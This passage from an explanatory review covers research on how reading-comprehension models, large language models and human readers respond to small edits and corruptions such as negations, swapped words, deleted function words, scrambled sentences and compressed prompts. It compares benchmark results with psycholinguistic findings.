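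The expected response is also debatable. If a passage names a Norse leader and a French king, the king is arguably a correct answer to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" Repeating the leader's name is still wrong, so the last column is more reliable than the one before it.

For comparison, Sen and Saffari added a word that should not affect the answer, such as "really" or "actually", and F1 fell by 2.1 to 6.1 points. Adding such a word therefore changed some answers, even though adding a negation left many unchanged.

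In their study of word order, Pham and colleagues also changed the meaning of sentences by swapping two nouns. For example, "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" RoBERTa still predicted with 99% confidence that the sentence about Phillips managing Apollo contained the answer. Across three types of model, 94.3% of the correct decisions on QNLI stayed the same after the swap, compared with 89.4% after a full shuffle of the question.

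In half of these examples the sentence had never contained the answer, so the decision should usually stay the same. Even if the models kept all of those decisions, they must have kept at least 88.6% of their "yes" decisions on the other half. Some of those "yes" decisions may be defensible, since a person who read that Apollo managed the Phillips missions might assume a slip and answer the intended question. The sentiment results are even weaker evidence. Models kept 97.8% of their correct decisions about whether a film review was positive, but whether a review is positive rarely depends on the order of two nouns.

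### Small changes to the passage

Function words in the passage can also decide the answer. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, tested this with computer-generated football reports. Each report has six sentences and exists in three versions:

| Version | Relevant text | Who scored the farthest goal? |
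|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres. Amanda Collins slotted in from 23 metres. | Naomi Daniel |
| Edited | Naomi Daniel *almost* curled in a goal from 26 metres. Amanda Collins slotted in from 23 metres. | Amanda Collins |
| Control | Amanda Collins slotted in from 23 metres. | Amanda Collins |

The control deals with distribution shift. A model trained on Wikipedia might fail on the edited report because it can't handle football or comparisons of distance. But if it answers both the baseline and the control correctly, it evidently can, and a mistake on the edited version is probably due to the edit. Let B, I and C be the sets of reports that the model answers correctly in the baseline, edited and control versions. The score is then

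DICE = |B ∩ I ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|,

where the bars denote the number of reports in a set. If a model answers 50 reports correctly in both the baseline and the control, and 10 of those in the edited version too, its score is 20%.

Schlegel and colleagues generated 4,200 such triples and tested twelve models, each trained separately on four datasets. The average score was 19% and the best was 40%. People answered 87% of a sample of 100 edited reports correctly. These are some of the results after training on SQuAD 1.1:

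| Model | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 12% |
| BERT-base | 84.9 | 13% |
| BERT-large | 89.4 | 15% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.3 | 16% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 94.4 | 29% |

From BiDAF to RoBERTa-large, F1 rises by more than 16 points while DICE barely changes. ALBERT-xxlarge, a much larger relative of BERT, scores only about a point higher than RoBERTa-large on SQuAD but almost twice as high on the edited reports. When most models score close to the maximum on a test, their scores can hide large differences in how they handle a word like "almost".

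When a model failed on the edited version, it gave the old answer 82% of the time. Since the average score was 19%, models kept the old answer in about two-thirds of the scored cases (0.81 × 0.82). They were mostly ignoring the edit rather than getting confused by it. Adverbs such as "almost" were hardest, with an average score of 14%, compared with 26% for explicit negation.

The models had seen adverbs such as "almost" in training, but had rarely needed to understand them to answer correctly. Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 questions from the four training sets where one of these expressions appeared near the answer. The expression affected the correct answer to only one question.

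The football reports are repetitive and artificial, but *contrast sets* apply the same idea to real test questions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits by hand to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. One item, from a test on the order of events, says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked" as an astronaut. The edit changes "once" to "before", which reverses the order. Deleting the function words would have made the two versions identical.

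They made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that one person can produce about 1,000 items in roughly a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests. Unlike Welbl and colleagues, they did not search for edits that fool a particular model, so the drop is better evidence of how often a model goes wrong on such changes.

Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. A model that answered 80% of items correctly and made its errors at random would get every item right in only 41% of four-item sets. Low consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the edits. A model could also be highly consistent without understanding the text, because no set can include every possible edit.

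### Added sentences that should not matter

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, produced the opposite error, an answer that changes when it should stay the same. They added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. Their program builds it from the question:

1. It changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
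2. It picks a false answer of a similar type, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the right answer.

For each question, the main test used whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the model's score most. Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on this test, and to 46.6 with a single sentence picked at random. The random sentence rarely misled people, whose scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

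Although the answer changes here, Jia and Liang attribute the error to overstability, the same weakness that makes models keep answers they should change. The model confuses a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution with one about ABC's domestic distribution because the two share so many words. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues found evidence for this in another reading model in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). They estimated how much each question word contributed to the model's answers, and found that added sentences were 50% more likely to mislead it if they contained the nouns it had relied on most.

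Word matching can't explain every such error, however. Jia and Liang also used a search to choose ten common English words to add, without drawing on the words of the question. This gibberish lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 46.1, so text that barely resembled the question also misled the models.

The same model can make both types of error, so insensitivity to one edit doesn't show that a model is stable in general. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", it repeated 75.6% of its correct answers. But when they put the harmless phrase "in not many words" before each question, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.5%.

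### Missing evidence and implausible sentences in large language models

Large language models can be told to abstain, so researchers can test whether they detect that necessary information is missing. In August 2026, *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova) tested this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require, so deleting that example should make both questions unanswerable.

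They made two versions of each puzzle, deleting a random example from one and the example whose loss affected the most questions from the other. The instructions were to use only the examples provided and answer "N/A" when these were not enough. Scores are the average share of exactly correct answers, counting abstentions as wrong.

| Model | Score, original | Score, targeted deletion | New abstentions, 106 altered puzzles |
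|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 2 |

The small drops in score reveal little, because each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. The lack of abstentions is more striking, but Majmudar and Filatova count abstentions by puzzle, and abstaining on a whole puzzle makes little sense when a model can still answer most of its questions.

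They also asked Gemini whether the original answers could still be worked out from the altered puzzles. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. It may have remembered the published puzzles or inferred a missing word from related forms. It may also have already been getting the affected questions wrong, so the changes didn't lower its score. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the gains could be luck. Scores for the affected questions alone would be a much better test of undersensitivity.

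*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested grammar more directly that April. It used sentences whose grammar conflicts with common sense, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". If asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, a reader who follows the grammar says no, while one who relies on the content words and their order says yes.

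The seven models, all released in 2024 or 2025, answered under three conditions: with the sentence alone, with sums scattered among its words ("The 2 cocktail + blended 3 = ...") that they had to ignore, and with sums that they had to solve. Emura and Sugawara kept only models and sentence types with high accuracy in the first condition, so the models could follow the grammar when there were no sums.

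Having to solve the sums made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini worse at implausible sentences relative to plausible ones, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. The other four models did worse on implausible sentences whenever sums were present, even if they didn't have to solve them. The unfamiliar format may have been enough to cause their errors.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made most of their new errors on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o often failed on passives too. Deleting the function words leaves a string that describes something sensible ("chef sent friend gift"). The models seem to have answered as if those words were missing, even though they had used them correctly when they had no sums to do.

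People may do the same. Among 14 participants, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points when they had no sums to solve to 6.4 points when they did. Emura and Sugawara considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

### Training against undersensitivity

If models ignore certain words because they can usually answer training questions without them, training on edited examples should help. Welbl and colleagues tested this on SQuAD 2.0 by adding questions with replaced names, labelled as unanswerable, to BERT's training data. They compared choosing the replacements at random with searching for ones that fooled the model.

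| Training | Questions on which the search succeeds | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random replacements | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With replacements found by search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random replacements worked better and barely changed the total score, because the model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained about as much on unanswerable ones. Part of the improvement may come from abstaining more readily rather than reading the names more carefully. The loss on answerable questions didn't occur on NewsQA, where random replacements reduced the search's success rate from 37.3% to 20.8% and F1 on answerable questions rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6.

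The retrained SQuAD model also did better on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. Its F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 with the most damaging sentences and from 74.9 to 76.5 with randomly chosen ones. All of those questions have answers, so abstaining more often could only have lowered the scores. The training must have taught the model something about matching the question to the right sentence. The improvement also supports Jia and Liang's view that both errors have a common cause.

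In another experiment, a smaller BERT was trained only on passages with a single candidate answer, such as one number for a "how many" question, and tested on passages with several. Adding the altered questions to its training data raised its F1 on numerical answers from 48.0 to 58.9. A model whose training passages included several candidates reached 80.5, so the altered questions made up only about a third of the difference.

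To correct the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues continued training DrQA on ordinary questions while rewarding it for being uncertain about the shortened ones. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the shortening procedure now left an average of 4.97 words in each question, up from 2.27. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can answer. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such effect.

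Schlegel and colleagues show that a model can learn a lot from examples in which the small words matter. A BERT-base model trained on 12,000 pairs of baseline and edited football reports scored 98% on DICE, against 13% for the same kind of model trained on SQuAD. The test reports used different sentence templates, so the model had not simply memorized the sentences. But a version trained without seeing the questions still answered 28% of the edited reports correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, so some of the model's success came from regularities in how the program wrote the reports. More varied data was not enough by itself, since another model scored 20% when trained on a mixture of all four ordinary datasets, below its 27% average when trained on each one separately.

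## Human readers given corrupted texts

A model that ignores "almost" is making a mistake, but people overlook small words too. Studies of people reading corrupted texts can separately measure whether readers notice the corruption, whether it slows them down, and whether they can still answer questions. A reader can miss a repeated "the" and still understand the sentence, or notice that a story is scrambled and still work out what happened. Only readers' accuracy on the questions is directly comparable with a model's score.

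### Questions people can still answer

Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions each from SQuAD 1.1 and RACE, all of which BERT had answered correctly on the intact passage. Annotators judged whether a person could still answer each question after each of four corruptions, counting it as solvable if the corrupted passage still contained a reasonable basis for the answer. BERT's scores on the same questions are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for RACE.

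| Corruption | SQuAD 1.1, solvable by people | SQuAD 1.1, BERT | RACE, solvable by people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7 | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5 | 75% | 85% |
| All words shuffled | 40% | 53.3 | 30% | 75% |
| Part-of-speech codes | 70% | 77.6 | 10% | 25% |

With only the content words left, people could answer all but one of the 40 questions, and BERT did slightly worse. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that BERT may rely on content words more than people do. That is hard to reconcile with the result, since BERT lost points even though all the content words were still there. The unfamiliar placeholders are a more likely cause of the drop.

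After a full shuffle, BERT does better than people, especially on RACE. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that it uses biases in the answer options that people can't easily see. But the two columns are also based on different standards. BERT gets credit for any right answer, including a lucky guess, while the annotators wanted a basis in the passage. BERT's score on RACE without the passage is 60% of its normal score, so up to 60% of the questions it normally gets right may not require the passage, which could account for most of the 75%.

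One RACE question is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who starts class by calling up each student for admiration and a high-five. The correct answer is that he praises his students one by one. BERT chose it from the fully shuffled passage, where the question appeared unsolvable for people. But the shuffled text still contains "admiration" and "individually", so a person who had to pick one of the four options might well have picked the same one.

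Twenty questions are too few to establish much. If annotators find 6 of 20 solvable, the true share for the whole test could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of 83%. The gap between 40% and 53.3 on SQuAD could easily be due to chance. The gap on RACE is harder to dismiss as chance, because BERT answered at least nine questions that the annotators considered unsolvable.

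The annotators did not look at passages with shuffled sentences, so for that corruption we have no human comparison on these tests.

### Guessing the missing words

A person who answers from content words alone may have filled in the missing words first. Sugawara and colleagues therefore also asked, for each question, whether a reader could guess the lost information and whether the answer depended on it. The passage about Ines and her boat can illustrate the four combinations of answers.

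| Deleted word | Can a reader guess it? | Question | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" before "teacher" | No, "the" fits equally well | Who got the boat? | No |
| "not" before "the mast" | No | What did the mechanic repair? | Yes |
| "for" before "the boat" | Yes | Who got the boat? | No |
| "to" before "Vik" | Yes, probably | Where did Ines arrive? | Yes, "from" would change it |

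Only the combination in the last row is a problem for the solvability rule, because there the reader has restored a word the question requires.

The annotators could guess the function words near the answer for 11 of the 20 SQuAD questions and 3 of the 20 RACE questions, but judged that none of those answers depended on the guessed words. After the word shuffles, they could hardly ever reconstruct the original order, so if a question was still solvable, it was usually because the order didn't matter.

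Finding no cases in 40 questions is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. Also, to decide that a word was unnecessary, an annotator has to imagine not having guessed it, which Sugawara and colleagues concede isn't easy. Someone who has read "Ines sailed Vik" as "Ines sailed to Vik" will probably feel that the content words alone gave the answer, so the method is likely to miss some cases.

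### Small errors that readers miss

Psychologists have studied much milder corruptions, usually a single error in a sentence. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked the eye movements of 51 students who read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet." Some versions repeated "the", some left it out and some repeated the noun. After each of these sentences, the students said whether anything was wrong with it.

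| Version | Students who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 3.1% |
| "the the swing" | 45.8% |
| "the" left out | 67.5% |
| "the swing swing" | 90.2% |

Students missed a repeated "the" more than half the time, even though they knew the experimenters would ask about errors. People probably miss it more often in ordinary reading.

Readers' eyes often skip short words, but this doesn't fully explain the missed repetitions. Students who looked directly at both copies of "the" still noticed the repetition only 65.6% of the time. Staub and colleagues propose that readers discount the second "the" because their eyes often land on a "the" they have already recognized in peripheral vision, so seeing the word twice usually doesn't mean it was printed twice. Readers are much less likely to read a noun twice by accident.

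*Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021), a review of this research, also reports that readers spent longer on a repeated "the" when they noticed it. When they didn't notice it, their eye movements were statistically indistinguishable from those on a correct sentence. *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) reaches the same conclusion. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* extends it to verbs that don't agree with their subjects. These measurements could still have missed a small disruption, and Huang and Staub point out that brain recordings might reveal one.

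Huang and Staub describe half a century of eye-tracking research showing that skilled readers look directly at most words and slow down almost at once when a word doesn't fit the grammar or meaning of the sentence. These findings contradict the education researcher Kenneth Goodman, who called reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game" in 1967 and argued, roughly, that people read by picking out keywords.

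Swapped words tell us more about grammar. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018), in *You That Read Wrong Again! A Transposed-Word Effect in Grammaticality Judgments*, asked French speakers to decide as fast as possible whether five words formed a grammatical sentence. They compared two kinds of ungrammatical sequence, which in English would be:

- "The white was cat big", which becomes a sentence if "was" and "cat" trade places.
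- "The white was cat slowly", which doesn't become a sentence with any single swap.

Both the 57 people in the laboratory and the 94 online were slower and less accurate on the repairable kind. Huang and Staub report that these participants wrongly accepted it on 12% to 16% of trials, compared with about 3% for the other kind. In Huang and Staub's own experiments, readers answered a question after each sentence instead of making a speeded judgment, and they missed about 14% of swaps.

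The readers accepted more of the sequences that a swap would make grammatical than of those it would not. If they had ignored word order, they would have accepted both kinds. They must therefore have been using grammar, which sometimes led them to see the words in the correct order. A model that keeps its answer after a swap may have done the same or may never have used word order, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

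Researchers disagree about why readers make this mistake. Mirault and colleagues think that readers recognize several words at once and can lose track of their order. But *The transposed-word effect provides no unequivocal evidence for parallel processing* reports the same effect in English when the words appear one at a time. Snell and Melo (2024), in *Do Love You Me?*, reply that most studies find a weaker effect with this presentation, which they take as evidence for some parallel reading.

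None of these experiments resembles deleting a third of the words in a SQuAD passage, which no reader would overlook. The experiments also tested understanding mostly on other, correct sentences, so they don't show directly that readers understood the faulty ones. The clearest evidence separating noticing errors from general reading ability comes from a small study of 17 children aged seven and eight, which Huang and Staub describe. The children answered 92% of the comprehension questions about correct sentences, but they reported an error in only 31% of the sentences with a missing "the" and 18% of those with a repeated one. They also reported errors in 17% of the correct sentences, so they were effectively unable to detect the repetition.

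### Inferring the intended sentence

One account of why readers repair errors treats language as a message sent over a noisy channel. The reader sees a sentence S_p and has to infer the sentence S_i that the writer intended. By Bayes' rule,

P(S_i | S_p) is proportional to P(S_i) × P(S_p | S_i).

The first factor is how likely someone is to say S_i. The second is how likely a slip by the writer or reader is to turn S_i into S_p.

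Huang and Staub describe a test of this account by Gibson and colleagues in 2013. Participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and then answered whether the daughter received something. Taken literally, the sentence means that the candle received the daughter, but people often answered as if it had said "to the daughter". They were much less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", although that sentence is just as odd.

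An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a writer is 1,000 times more likely to mean that the daughter got the candle than the reverse, and that a "to" is mistakenly left out of one sentence in 100 but mistakenly added to only one in 10,000. For the sentence without "to", the odds in favour of the sensible meaning are about 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 to 1. For the sentence with "to", they are about 1,000 × 0.0001, or 1 to 10, so the reader should accept that the candle received the daughter.

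The account also predicts that people will make fewer repairs when implausible sentences are common, because the implausible meaning is then more likely to be intended. Gibson and colleagues found this when they included more implausible sentences in the experiment. But Huang and Staub caution that the question about the daughter may have prompted people to look for a sensible meaning. A person can notice that a word is missing and deliberately answer the question the experimenter seems to be asking.

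If people read this way, deleting function words should do little harm when the passage says what they expect. When it says something surprising, the same habit should lead them to misread it confidently. GPT-4o and two other models made similar errors while solving sums, but many of these involved ignoring a "to" that was present, as in "The chef sent the friend to the gift". People seldom did that in the 2013 experiment. Because the tasks were different, this is only weak evidence that the models' errors don't come from the same kind of inference.

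### Scrambled sentences and stories

Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, looked at how the brain responds to heavier scrambling. They made up to seven swaps of neighbouring words in 12-word sentences. They then showed the sentences one word at a time to 47 people in a brain scanner and measured activity in the areas that respond most to language.

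Mollica and colleagues found that the response in the language areas did not fall, even after seven swaps. It fell only when they moved related words far apart, as when "Larger firms and international companies tended to offer the biggest pay rises" became "larger international tended biggest rises and the to firms companies offer pay". The response to sentences like this was as low as the response to a list of unconnected words. They conclude that the language areas combine nearby words that belong together, whether or not their order is grammatical.

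People did notice the scrambling. A single swap lowered the average naturalness rating by two points on a seven-point scale, and seven swaps lowered it by more than four. When another group tried to put the words back in order, their success fell with each additional level of scrambling. In the scanner, participants only had to say whether a certain word had appeared, so the experiment didn't test whether they understood the sentences.

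Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, suggest instead that people may repair locally scrambled sentences as they read. They revealed each sentence one word at a time and let participants rearrange the words after each new one. Participants could turn most locally scrambled sentences into fairly grammatical ones, but had much more trouble with sentences presented in reverse word order.

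Among 21 people in the scanner, the language areas' response to backward sentences was about 67% of their response to normal ones. Reversing a sentence keeps every word next to the same neighbours, so the areas should have responded fully if they only combined nearby words. Grammatical nonsense, made by replacing the content words with unrelated ones, produced about 97% of the normal response. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the language areas respond fully when the reader can build a grammatical structure, if necessary after restoring the word order.

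Repairing the sentences seems to take effort. Backward sentences produced a stronger response than normal ones in a separate set of brain areas that are active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Mollica and colleagues had already found increased activity in some of these areas for scrambled sentences.

The same two explanations are possible for the results from Sugawara and colleagues' annotators. Readers may not need word order to understand these sentences, or they may need it and restore it. The results with backward sentences support the second explanation, at least for small disruptions. They don't show what people do in a reading test, where words may be much further from their original places and readers have as much time as they like.

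In *Summarizing Scrambled Stories* (1977), Kintsch, Mandel and Kozminsky had people read stories with the paragraphs in the wrong order. The readers took longer than with intact stories, but wrote summaries that were about as good. The extra reading time suggests that they worked the order out. From the summaries alone, the experimenters might have concluded that order is irrelevant to understanding a story. Scores on a reading comprehension test have the same limitation, since they don't show how much work an answer took.

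### How much the words alone reveal

People can cope with lost grammar partly because grammar often repeats information that the words' meanings already provide. From "chopped", "chef" and "onion", a reader can tell that the chef chopped the onion. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often the words alone are enough. They took sentences from real texts and reduced each to its verb, subject and object. They showed participants the verb and then the two nouns in random order, without endings that would give away the answer, and asked which noun did the action.

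English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time across four versions of the experiment, which collected 329 sets of responses. Russian speakers, whose language marks subjects and objects mainly with word endings, chose correctly 87% of the time. The researchers also trained small neural networks on a similar task in 30 languages and got a median accuracy of 87%, though the networks' input included case endings in languages that have them.

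Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary to tell who did what to whom in at most 10% to 15% of sentences. This seems too low, because a person guessing will still pick the right noun half the time. If people knew the answer for a share k of the sentences and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 89% then gives k = 78%, so grammar would be necessary in about 22% of the sentences. Roughly a fifth of the individual sentences had an accuracy of 80% or lower, which is consistent with this estimate.

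Other features of the experiment push the estimate down again. Participants saw only three words, while a reader has the rest of the sentence and the passage. The experiment also left out sentences with pronouns, which were 85% of the original English sample. English pronouns often show their role by their form ("she" or "her"). When Mahowald and colleagues allow for this, they estimate that word order is redundant about 95% of the time. The 95% figure applies to shuffled passages but not to passages without function words, because removing the usual stopwords also removes the pronouns.

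These numbers support the best defence of models that tolerate corrupted text. Suppose a perfect reader of English takes a test on who did what to whom, with the words in each sentence shuffled. The reader will still answer most of the questions correctly, because the words alone usually determine the answer. It would be absurd to conclude from the small drop in score that the reader doesn't know grammar. Even a model that failed every time grammar was essential would lose only a little on average. Mahowald and colleagues make this point about language models that do well after training on scrambled text. Such results may be unsurprising, they argue, if word order is redundant nine times out of ten, but would be puzzling if it were redundant only six times out of ten.

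The second part of the defence is that models do use word order when the words alone would mislead them. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained a simple classifier to tell whether a noun was a subject or an object from the vector that BERT or GPT-2 computed for it. They then tested the classifier separately on nouns in their usual role and nouns in an unusual one, such as "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef".

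For nouns in their usual role, the classifier was accurate from the first layer, since "chef" looks like a subject in any position. For nouns in unusual roles, it was mostly wrong in the early layers and became accurate only in the later ones, after the network had combined information from the whole sentence. It could also distinguish a noun's role in an ordinary sentence from its role in the same sentence with the subject and object swapped. When sentences were shuffled so that no word moved more than two places, a classifier trained on them did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles.

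Papadimitriou and colleagues warn that an average over ordinary sentences would have hidden this. Most nouns in such sentences are in their usual roles, so average accuracy is high in every layer and the later layers appear to contribute nothing. An average score on a reading test can hide a model's use of grammar in the same way.

But a model need not use this information when it answers a question. In the football reports of Schlegel and colleagues, models usually kept their old answer when adding "almost" changed the correct one. Redundancy can't excuse these errors, because nothing else in the report indicated that the shot had missed, and people usually answered correctly. Redundancy does mean that a model can do well on corrupted passages without being ignorant of grammar, but it doesn't excuse errors on passages where the grammar changes the answer.

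The experiment by Mahowald and colleagues also doesn't cover the most severe corruptions, because it gave people a verb with its own subject and object. When all the words of a passage are mixed together, a reader first has to work out which words belonged to the same sentence. The annotators for Sugawara and colleagues found only 30% to 40% of questions solvable in that condition, so BERT's higher scores there need another explanation, such as the answer options in RACE.

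A test's redundancy depends on its questions as well as its language. In the English sample, only 8% of the sentences had a living being as both subject and object. These were harder than average because the roles are often reversible, as in "Petrarch meets Laura", which is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". But a question writer could make every question about roles like these, for example "Who got the boat?"

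### The same problem in tests for people

Educational researchers found this problem with human readers long before anyone tested BERT. Schools have used cloze tests, in which students fill in words removed from a passage, to measure reading comprehension. Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin, in *Cloze as a Measure of Intersentential Comprehension* (1982), found that scrambling the passage's sentences barely affected the scores. Students can fill in most blanks using the surrounding words in the same sentence, which scrambling doesn't change.

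The students could presumably follow a text from one sentence to the next, but the test did not require it, so a high score was not evidence of that ability. Shuffling the sentences barely lowered BERT's score on SQuAD 1.1, which supports the same conclusion about that benchmark.

Reading tests for people also contain questions that can be answered without the passage. Keenan and Betjemann showed this for a standard test of children's reading in *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test Without Reading It* (2006). People who hadn't seen the passages did better than chance on many of the questions. A child who reads badly but knows a lot about the world could therefore get a respectable comprehension score and miss out on help.

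Test designers can use the same remedy for children and for models, which is to measure how well they do without the passage and replace the questions they can answer that way. An examiner who discovers that a test is flawed can still talk to the child or ask for a summary of a story, but a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD can't hold a conversation or write a summary.

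## Large language models given corrupted text

A prompted large language model might handle corrupted text better than a fine-tuned BERT because it is much larger, its training data contain plenty of typos, notes and fragments, and it can often reason at length before answering. Some corruptions still lower its score by several points, while others have almost no effect, and the loss depends heavily on the question.

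### Deleting function words

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, deleted stopwords, punctuation or both from the input of four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used two tests, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and no passages, so the deletions affect the questions. BABILong hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books and asks about them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

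| Model | MMLU, intact | MMLU, no stopwords | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, intact | BABILong, no stopwords | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 |

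Removing stopwords lowers MMLU scores by 3 to 6.5 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models keep only 63% to 73% of their advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, BERT kept 84% of its advantage on RACE. The comparison is rough because a short exam question has less redundancy than a passage.

Removing punctuation lowers scores by an average of 3.9 points on BABILong and 1.1 on MMLU. Removing stopwords lowers them by 5.8 and 5.3 points, and two of the four models lose less on BABILong than on MMLU. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the losses as especially pronounced on BABILong, which is true of punctuation but barely true of stopwords. Punctuation may matter more on BABILong because it separates an inserted fact from the book text around it.

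They also had GPT-4o delete only the words and punctuation marks it judged safe to remove. Accuracy still fell by an average of 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong. They attribute this to models storing information about the preceding text at tokens that look unimportant. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's internal vectors for a single token. Reconstruction worked best for determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation, and worst for nouns. If models use these tokens for storage, deleting "the" could lower accuracy even where the word adds nothing to the meaning.

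Some of the BABILong results are hard to reconcile with this. Mistral and Qwen scored lower after GPT-4o's cautious deletions (31.2% and 30.8%) than when all stopwords and punctuation were removed (31.4% and 32.2%). GPT-4o may have altered other words while copying thousands of tokens, or the differences may be noise. Replacing each deleted word with a neutral filler, as Sugawara and colleagues did for BERT, would help separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of losing a place to store information.

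Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, removed common words one at a time from prompts given to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Removing every "the" had almost no effect on scores, but removing "a" lowered them. Removing the same word did more harm in long prompts than in short ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues too suggest that models use such words to store information, though "a" can also carry meaning, as in "five dollars a box".

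Deleting half of the words at random hardly changed the average F1 on questions about single long documents (14.9 to 14.6), but it cut accuracy on maths word problems from 33.7% to 3.0%. A long document may repeat the relevant fact, while a word problem usually gives each number once. The F1 on intact documents was also so low that it had little room to fall.

F1 stayed steady after the random deletion, but in a sample of answers about long texts, the share with made-up content rose from 33% to 65%.

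### Compressed prose

Developers usually pay for language models by the token, so they have a reason to shorten prompts. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite passages of up to 1,000 words in a terse notation, where "HEAT→EXPANSION" means that heat causes expansion. This saved an average of 41.5% of the tokens, which they describe as roughly half. For comparison, they used LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the words it predicts to be least important, and set it to keep half the tokens.

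OpenAI models then answered two sets of multiple-choice questions about the passages, one on the main facts and one on fine details such as exact figures and conditions. In the detail set, the wrong options differed only slightly from the right one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Model | Intact | Telegraph English | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline facts | GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
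| Headline facts | GPT-4o-mini | 99.1 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Headline facts | GPT-4.1-nano | 98.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Fine details | GPT-4o | 99.6 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Fine details | GPT-4o-mini | 93.8 | 84.3 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested on both headline facts and fine details, loses 3.4 points on the former and 9.5 on the latter with the same kind of compression. One legal passage set a deadline of "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice". The notation shortened this to "30D-AFTER-NOTICE", which is enough to answer most questions but not whether the deadline was in calendar or business days.

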